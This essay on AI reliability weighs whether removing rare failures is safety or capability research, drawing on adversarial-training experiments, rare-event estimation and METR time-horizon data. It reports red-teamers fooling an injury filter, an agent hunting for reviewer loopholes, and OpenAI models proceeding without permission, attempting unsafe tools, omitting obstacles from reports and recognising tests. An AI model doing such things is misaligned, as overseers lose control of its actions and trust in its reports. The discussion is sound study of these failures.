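Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a small problem. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took a language model that continues stories and built a classifier to block any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. They treated injuries in the stories as stand-ins for catastrophes. Redwood Research later recalled aiming for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, which it thought would have been a first for deep learning.

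Even without adversarial training, a strict threshold on the filter cut the share of injurious continuations of ordinary stories from about 2.4% to a few in 100,000. But contractors trying to fool the filter, using software that suggested changes to the text, needed only 13 minutes on average to find an injury it missed. Adversarial training raised the average to 26 minutes with the software, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

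Adversarial training doubled the time an attacker needed, but half an hour of work is still not much of an obstacle, and Redwood admitted that it had fallen short of its goal. The training did not change performance on ordinary stories, so the classifiers would have scored equally well on a conventional test before and after it. That supports Ngo's premise that research on average performance is not rewarded for removing rare failures.

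### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer who can't find a failure may still be able to estimate how likely one is. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using tiny models with one to four layers that always choose their most likely next token (a word or word fragment). They fed the models random text and estimated how often a particular token would come out. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of text, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs. That many random runs would most likely never produce a token with a probability of one in a million.

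One group of methods used importance sampling, which samples inputs that cause the rare event more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. If the method makes an input 10,000 times more common, each failure on that input counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The other group extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The better of these methods splits the activity into two parts and treats them as independent, so it can recombine the parts from 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

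Both groups of methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling requires finding an actual failure before counting it. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to calculate how likely that output is. A model that behaves badly only after some secret signal might be similar. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for such a model on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. The factor r would then be finite but enormous, so the estimates have to reach far into the tail.

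In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found a weakness in the earlier comparison. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such results using the known true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which moves step by step through the model's internal states towards the rare event, did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method did best because it tends to overestimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. These results come from the same tiny models and cover only single tokens.

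Studies of larger models have had to define failure more loosely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models and had another model judge the answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single attempt, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them with 10,000 attempts at each. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered version and reweighted the results. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

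Errors by the judge limit how far such figures can be trusted. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one answer flagged over 10,000 attempts each, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

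Their method needs access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It generates prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and searches for similar prompts with even more severe results. To estimate the probability of a dangerous result, it multiplies the fractions kept at each step by the fraction of the final group that crosses the danger line. If it keeps the worst tenth three times and half of the final group crosses the line, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, the method provoked extremely long replies and estimated their probability for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, though, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities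 don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

Forecasting takes a different route from small tests to large deployments. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. They converted it into a score ψ = −log(−log p) and looked at the most dangerous prompts in the test. Near the top of the ranking, the score exceeded by one prompt in n roughly follows a straight line:

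log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores and extended the line to larger n. A test with 1,000 prompts then gives a prediction for the worst prompt in 100,000.

For requests about making dangerous substances, 72% of the forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

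*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on what users actually send. The method takes anonymized conversations with an earlier model and has the new model write the next reply. It correctly predicted the direction of error trends for GPT-5 models 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. But a summary of the work, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), says the method can't measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

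### Reasons for assuming the worst

People prepare for the worst for several reasons, some of which don't imply that the worst is likely. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the injury classifier, lists these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) and argues that AI safety researchers often confuse them.

One reason is that an AI agent may be optimizing against the people overseeing it. Suppose reviewers of an agent's plans close 99 of 100 equally obvious loopholes. An agent that picks plans at random will use the remaining loophole 1% of the time, but a capable agent trying to get past the reviewers will use it every time. The rarity of dangerous plans doesn't make such an agent safe, because it is looking for them.

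A blind process choosing from mostly bad options is different from an adversary looking for a bad one. Some researchers expect training to produce misaligned models because most of the models it could find are misaligned. Shlegeris replies that training doesn't look for bad models, so what matters is how common they are, and he admits that he recently confused the two arguments himself. The research organization FAR.AI adds a complication in *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* (2023). When one AI system grades another during training, the training rewards the graded system for exploiting the grader's errors. Training can therefore search out the grader's weak points without any hostile intent.

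Other reasons concern planning. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, mostly because a method that is secure under this assumption will also work in easier conditions. Someone who thinks that AI will probably turn out fine may work on unusually bad scenarios because effort makes the most difference when the odds are about even. By the same reasoning, someone who expects disaster should work on unusually good ones. It can also make sense to guard against many unlikely dangers, because a hundred independent ones with a probability of 0.1% each add up to a risk of nearly 10%. Shlegeris's example of such a danger is a terrorist who joins the people labelling training data and poisons it. Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

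These reasons require different measures. Maximum loss is the appropriate measure against an optimizer, and tail performance is appropriate for a blind process or a long list of accidents. The cryptographer's assumption is a judgment about which problem is most useful to solve, not a prediction of what will happen.

### Rare errors in school mathematics

Christiano's argument about method is convincing. If one error can be irreversible, developers have to search for failures, estimate their probability or rule them out by other means before anything goes wrong. But his argument doesn't restrict these methods to safety. *Learning with catastrophes* counts any event as a catastrophe if it is so bad that nobody will accept it even once. An error that wiped out a bank's records would qualify, whether people called it a safety failure or bad engineering.

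The methods also work on harmless errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues do, to estimate how often language models get school mathematics problems wrong. On one type of problem, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed about 2.5 times in 10,000 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 6 times, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would almost certainly miss. Most people would call the model with the lower error rate more capable.

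## The objection that reliability is part of capability

If a model that makes fewer rare errors is more capable for that reason, research on rare errors looks like capability research. This is the main objection to the worst-case criterion. In steps, it runs:

1. A system is able to do a task only if it succeeds as often as the task requires.
2. High-stakes tasks require several nines of reliability.
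3. Research that removes rare failures therefore extends what a system can do.
4. So it is capability research.

Suppose a company pays a million invoices a month and has no clerks to check them. An agent that gets 99% of them right makes 10,000 errors a month, and most managers would say it can't do the job. An engineer who cuts its error rate to one in a million has made it capable of doing the job.

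### What counts as being able

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that a lucky success doesn't show an ability, since even a beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once. J. L. Austin pointed out that a good golfer who misses a very short putt could still have holed it, so one failure doesn't rule out an ability. Ability therefore requires more than one success but not success every time. Romy Jaster argues in *Agents' Abilities* (2020) that, roughly, a person has the ability to do something if she does it in a large enough share of the relevant situations in which she intends to, and that the context determines how large is large enough.

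Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin apply this tradition to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They propose, roughly, that having a capability means that a model would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their quotation marks), and they spend much of the paper making this idea precise for language models. Their definition includes reliable success, so it supports the first premise, as Jaster's account does.

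The required rate of success varies enormously, however. A chess player who beats a grandmaster in one game out of a hundred can sometimes beat a grandmaster, and the other 99 games do nobody any harm. Chess players don't need to settle whether this counts as an ability, because they measure strength on a continuous scale. Under the Elo rating system, a player with a rating d points above an opponent's has an expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) of

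1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a rating lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%, and a lead of 1,200 points gives 99.9%, so each extra nine against the same opponent is worth about 400 points. A strong player who stops losing occasional games to weak ones has become better at chess, and people would not normally call her training safety work. This example strongly supports the objection that reliability is part of capability.

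The success rate required to call someone capable of a task depends on the stakes and the alternatives. If one patient in ten died after a routine appendix operation, no hospital would say that the surgeon could do it. But if a patient is certain to die without an operation that nobody else will attempt, a surgeon who succeeds half the time can do something remarkable. The required rate can also be very low. A criminal who wants a model to break into a server may need only one success in a hundred attempts, so a model that is useless for security engineering could still be capable of the break-in.

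The first premise is therefore true, but it makes capability depend on the job as well as on the system. Suppose the company hires a clerk to approve every payment above $10,000. The agent may now succeed as often as its job requires, although nobody has changed the agent. Insurance against mistaken payments could have the same effect. People who worry about capability research worry about more powerful systems, not about arrangements like these.

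Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying limits the objection more seriously. A surgeon who operates superbly but, once in 10,000 operations, removes a healthy kidney to sell it is dangerous, but she doesn't lack surgical ability. She would have done the right operation if she had tried, and more surgical training would not stop her. Similarly, an agent that competently sends the company's money somewhere it has no permission to send it doesn't lack the ability to handle the money properly. The first premise applies only when a system attempts a task and fails, so research that prevents this kind of misconduct need not add to the system's capabilities.

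### How many nines a job needs

The best-known statement of the second premise comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the path from a demonstration to a product as "a march of nines", with each nine taking the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He recalled a perfect ride in a driverless car in about 2014, and guessed that his five years at Tesla had added two or three nines, with more still to go.

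Karpathy limits the claim to work in which failures do great damage. He includes professional software, where a security hole could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, but not casual programming with a chatbot. Patel adds that speed makes the requirement harder to meet. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years, but a coding agent would do the same amount of work, and so make its mistake, in far less time.

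The claim that every nine takes equal work is one engineer's rule of thumb, and he wasn't sure how many nines his own team had gained. Patel also pointed out that much of the work on driving went into basic perception, which newer AI models already have. Karpathy doubted that this saves as much work as Patel's point implies.

If the rule that each added nine takes equal effort is roughly right, it explains why a laboratory might neglect reliability even while regarding it as a capability. Raising a benchmark score from zero to 90%, then to 99%, then to 99.9% adds 90 points, then 9, then 0.9, for the same effort each time. A manager who funds projects by the points they add will stop early. Ngo's argument for giving rare failures their own specialists therefore holds even if the specialists are doing capability research.

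Some industries set explicit reliability targets. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States expect any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour, and they don't allow a single fault to cause one. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. For equipment that seldom has to act, such as an emergency shutdown system, the lowest level allows failure on between one in ten and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and the highest allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

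These targets support the second premise, but they limit only dangerous failures, and a system can fail at its job in other ways. An autopilot that switches itself off and hands control to an alert pilot has stopped flying the aircraft without causing a catastrophe. Many high-stakes jobs need very high reliability only in avoiding disaster, which a system can have even if it often needs help. For example, an invoice agent that stops to ask a clerk about one payment in a hundred has only two nines of unaided success, but it could still have eight nines of reliability against sending money to a fraudster.

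The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy himself as saying that people should think of an agent as almost like "an employee or an intern". Interns make plenty of mistakes, but they are still useful if they ask before doing anything drastic and report honestly what they have done.

The difference between success and avoiding disaster also weakens the third premise, that removing rare failures extends what a system can do. Engineers sometimes remove such failures by letting the system do less. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, recommends nine ways to make business agents more reliable. Several of them restrict the agent by having it take reversible actions by default, wait for human approval before irreversible ones, and hand a case to a person when its confidence is low. He counts an explicit handover as completed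 work. These measures let a company use an agent for more jobs, but the agent itself can do no more than before and is often allowed to do less.

### Who will pay for the nines

Developers have a commercial reason to make their systems reliable. Mungel argues that companies' decisions to adopt software depend on whether people can rely on it, not just on whether it usually works. He cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 51% of organizations using AI had experienced at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third reported consequences from inaccurate results. The survey shows that failures are common enough for customers to notice, but not that customers would pay for 99.999% or 99.9999% reliability.

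AI companies sell alignment as well as accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its page for the flagship model it launched in September 2026, calls the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. OpenAI also said the model was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope. Customers can't easily check such claims. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations.

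Karpathy's rule makes it possible to estimate how many nines a profit-seeking developer will add. Suppose an agent handles N tasks a year, a disaster costs its customers h, and each nine costs W. Going from k nines to k + 1 removes nine tenths of the remaining disasters, so it saves the customers

0.9 · N · 10^(−k) · h

a year. If the developer can charge customers for a year's savings, it will keep adding nines until this amount falls below W.

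Suppose customers run 100 million tasks (N), each disaster costs them $10,000 (h), and each additional nine of reliability costs the developer $10 million (W). The fifth nine prevents 9,000 disasters and saves customers $90 million, so it is worth paying for. The sixth prevents 900 and saves them only $9 million, so the developer stops at five. Now suppose each disaster also costs third parties $990,000, for a total of $1 million. Counting everyone's losses, the sixth nine is worth $900 million, the seventh $90 million and the eighth $9 million, so seven nines would be worth paying for, two more than the market supplies.

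The size of this shortfall doesn't depend on most of the invented figures. If every nine costs the same, it is roughly

log₁₀(total harm / harm to customers)

so each tenfold increase in that ratio leaves one more nine that nobody will buy. Fines and lawsuits would reduce the shortfall by making the developer or its customers pay for some of the harm to strangers.

The third premise is convincing for the first five nines of reliability, which make the agent good enough to sell. The sixth and seventh don't make it suitable for any additional job its customers want done. Even if the job "requires" seven nines, that requirement exists to protect strangers whom a disaster would hurt, which is what most people mean by safety.

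### A more capable model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that reliability has commercial value but is hard to count entirely as capability. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had dropped its plan to release the model in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems,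 as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it described its work to users.

The decision partly supports the third premise. OpenAI had a model that customers would probably have wanted, and its failure to stay within limits kept it off the market. A researcher who had fixed the problem in August would have given the company a product to sell in October. It is less certain that the problem was rare. Mint describes the model as "occasionally" going ahead without permission, which could mean one task in ten or one in 10,000. A one-in-ten fault would show up in an ordinary average over tests of permission-seeking.

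The case also counts against treating reliability as a single capability. Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within its limits and preventing "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up. An agent that keeps looking for a way past an obstacle will finish more tasks, but it may also get past obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. It can become more reliable at finishing its work while becoming less reliable at staying within its limits. OpenAI evidently saw the result as a more capable model with worse alignment, although someone who took the objection literally would have to say that its capability had risen in one respect and fallen in another.

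OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the model for customers' hardest projects.

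The new model had not fully solved the problems that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its scores harder to trust. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, and the model OpenAI released was still worse at it than GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since September. Commercial pressure seems to have pushed OpenAI to bring alignment back to roughly its earlier level, but evidently not to improve on every point before release.

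### The special case fallacy

Even if safety is part of capability, capability research in general won't necessarily produce it. Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, calls assuming otherwise *the special case fallacy*. In his analogy, flying to the moon and climbing a ladder both take a person away from the Earth, but someone who wants to reach the moon shouldn't work on ladders.

Gao's analogy is consistent with the objection's fourth step. A rocket engineer is working on getting away from the Earth, and a researcher who removes rare failures may be working on capability. The analogy refutes a conclusion that people often draw from that step, that laboratories can pursue capability in whatever way is easiest and expect safety to follow. Supporting that conclusion would require evidence that ordinary progress also removes the dangerous failures.

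Gao also argues that the two aims often conflict. He says that making a neural network more robust against attacks generally makes it less capable, because average-case and worst-case performance compete for the same resources. He attributes this to superposition, a way for a network to store more concepts than it has neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for 1,000 completely separate concepts, or for many more if they may overlap slightly, which lets the network do more with the same number of neurons. But the overlap also causes interference, meaning that activating one concept faintly activates others.

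Suppose the concept "this payment is approved" has a strength of 1 when active, and many other concepts each overlap with it by 0.05. An ordinary invoice activates five of them, producing a false signal of at most 0.25, which the network can filter out. A fraudster who designs an invoice to activate 40 of them produces a false signal of 2, twice as strong as a real approval. The overlap barely affects performance on ordinary invoices, and removing it would leave room for fewer concepts.

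The explanation is plausible, and researchers often find that training image classifiers to resist attacks lowers their accuracy on ordinary pictures. But when Redwood Research trained its injury filter against attackers, the filter became modestly harder to fool and did no worse on ordinary stories. Competition for resources also matters most when resources are scarce. A developer with a larger network and more training data might improve both worst-case and average performance, even if ignoring attacks would have improved the average more.

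A conflict between two aims also doesn't show that only one of them is a capability. A car designer may have to give up some acceleration to get better fuel economy, but both are measures of how good the car is. Gao's trade-off is a reason to expect that rare failures will need their own research, as Ngo argued, but it doesn't settle what people should call that research.

One person who replied to Gao thought he had missed a stronger argument, orthogonality. Orthogonality means that a system's ability and its goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Making models better at pursuing arbitrary goals is then unlikely to make them safe unless developers also get better at steering them. This person thought that anyone who accepts that argument can skip the details about average and worst cases.

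Orthogonality is a good answer where the danger comes from bad goals, as in the example of the surgeon who steals kidneys. It has little bearing on mistakes, such as a surgeon's hand slipping or an invoice agent misreading a decimal point. The invoice agent's goal doesn't need correcting, and greater skill may be what developers should want for that kind of failure. The argument about special cases is still necessary for systems that have good goals but make mistakes.

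Another respondent accepted Gao's point but argued that alignment research should currently look much more like capability research than it does, while admitting that this rested on a very unpopular view. The two positions are compatible. Gao shows that safety being a kind of capability doesn't by itself make a method good for safety, but a particular method could still be good for other reasons.

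### Whether research can be both

The fourth premise follows from the third if "capability research" means any research that extends what a system can do. But this doesn't show that the research isn't safety research unless no project can be both, and there is little reason to think so. The engineers who designed better railway brakes were working on safety, and their brakes prevented accidents. The same brakes let railway companies run heavier trains at higher speeds and make money from the extra traffic.

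The objection does show that funders can't use the worst-case criterion to find projects that leave capability alone. Some funders want such projects because they fear that better AI will arrive before anyone can control it, and removing failures can speed up its arrival. Nobody will buy a household robot that injures a child once a month. If its makers remove that failure, they can sell a million robots. If those robots also have a rarer and much worse failure that the same work didn't fix, the improvement has exposed the public to it sooner. People usually expect this kind of harm from capability research, but here it comes from work that ordinary people would call safety engineering.

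The effect should be weaker for nines of reliability that customers don't pay for. In the earlier example, buyers are content with five nines, so a researcher who adds a sixth and seventh protects third parties without making the product much easier to sell. Whether a project on rare failures speeds up deployment therefore depends on whether the failures it removes were keeping the product off the market.

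Ngo's table can't easily represent a project that does a lot for both aims. He puts capability research at one corner and alignment research at the opposite one, so a project can move towards alignment only by moving away from capability. Better brakes would have to sit in the middle, next to projects that do little for either aim. Scoring each project separately on how much it adds to capability and how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe would distinguish better brakes from those projects.

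## What each extra nine of reliability makes possible

A job often fails if any one of its steps fails. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish such a job, if it has 100 independent steps, with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. A third nine per step (99.9%) raises that to 90%, and a fourth (99.99%) raises it to 99%.

Each extra nine also makes the longest chain of steps an agent can practically complete ten times longer. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% that rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,930. An engineer can therefore turn an agent that manages an hour of work into one that manages ten by making errors at each step ten times rarer, without teaching the agent anything new. This is a strong reason to count reliability as part of capability.

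The calculation holds only where one failure ruins the whole job. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the nonprofit METR publishes its measurements of AI agents, treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent that solves 99% of them still has 990 right answers. By contrast, the steps in debugging a complex system depend on one another, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

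The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes mistakes. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong. This adds a nine to its per-step reliability, from 99% to 99.9%, and the agent finishes the 100-step job 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's main measure, attributes most of the recent growth in the length of tasks agents can complete to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

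### A constant chance of failure

METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. METR times people on each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

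The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the shape of that curve with a single assumption: the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human work. If h is this failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−ht)

The same formula describes radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln(2)/h. The horizon at any other success rate p is ln(1/p)/h. Dividing one by the other removes h:

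T(p) = T(50%) · log₂(1/p)

The factor log₂(1/p) is 0.32 at 80%, 0.15 at 90% and 0.0145 at 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of 8.7 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 52 seconds. Each further nine divides the horizon by ten. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

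Ord used the model to estimate how long reliable agents would take to arrive. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and each further nine takes two more years. METR (2026) later estimated faster growth, with a doubling time of 131 days on data since 2023 and 89 days on data since 2024. If the fastest of these rates continued, each further nine would take about ten months.

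### A failure rate that falls as the task goes on

Ord noticed that people didn't fit his model, which assumes a constant failure rate. People succeeded at about half of METR's tasks at 1.5 hours, so the model predicts a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours. (Ord wrote 6.25%, but his squaring rule gives 0.4%.) People actually succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours.

Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

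S(t) = e^(−(λt)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's model. When k is above 1, failure becomes more likely as time passes, as with a car part that wears out. When k is below 1, failure becomes less likely as time passes. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model he tested, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, he found a value of about 0.37.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained that a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him. What did was that k came out significantly below 1 for every single model. He puts the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. The horizon formula keeps its form, except that the factor is now raised to the power 1/k:

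T(p) = T(50%) · (log₂(1/p))^(1/k)

If k is 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour 50% horizon has a 99% horizon of about half a minute, and each further nine divides that horizon by 46 instead of 10. If k is 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the agent's 99% horizon is 5.4 minutes. The table shows the chance of success on tasks of different lengths for any human or machine with a 10-hour 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
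|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 98.5% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A low k means higher success rates on long tasks and lower ones on short tasks. But the formula implies that a human professional who can complete half of all 10-hour tasks fails 6% of one-minute tasks and has a 99% horizon of under half a second, which is hard to believe. A curve that fits well for tasks lasting hours may be wrong for very short ones.

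The falling failure rate, which Hamilton interprets as a sign that agents overcome problems as they go, could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord had pointed out in 2025. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. After ten hours, nearly all the attempts still running are on the easy tasks, so the overall failure rate has dropped more than fortyfold, even though the agent has not become more reliable on any task. An operator who sees an agent work for nine hours without trouble may therefore have learned only that the task was easy.

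### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR fits a different curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of failure grow by the same factor each time the task length doubles. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. The two curves are nearly the same at success rates between 20% and 80%. At 99%, Ord says, the log-logistic horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull one, so half a minute would become about ten minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope that implies about three minutes for the same agent. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

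More testing could settle the matter, but Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves where failures are about one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has a few hundred at most. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the short tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score only 99% on them.

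Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. An agent's success rate is therefore almost the same across that range, and a tiny change in the required rate could move its horizon from one end to the other. Several of the estimates for the 10-hour agent fall within it.

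### The horizons METR has measured

METR's published time horizons already drop steeply between a 50% and an 80% success rate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives both figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those METR first released for Opus 4.5. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

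| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | at most 19% |

A constant failure rate predicts a share of 32%, and the Weibull with k = 0.6 predicts 15%. All four shares are below 32%, but METR takes both horizons from its own fitted curve, so the shares can't show which curve is right. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord, who had expected its k to be close to the human value because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was ordinary. Hamilton's estimate was instead similar to those for other AI agents, and Ord suspects noise in the data.

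Estimates are considerably noisy even at 50% reliability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was then using.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, gives results from a harder task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If that week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, Astra's 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes at a constant failure rate and about 2 minutes under the Weibull. At the new pace,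 gaining a nine takes a year at a constant failure rate and about 20 months under the Weibull. Ord's original estimate was two years, so the Weibull's steeper curve cancels most of the benefit of faster progress.

The new tests also included work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A one-week time horizon on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't imply a one-week horizon on every kind of work.

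Success rates are much lower on real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for similar data from Google.

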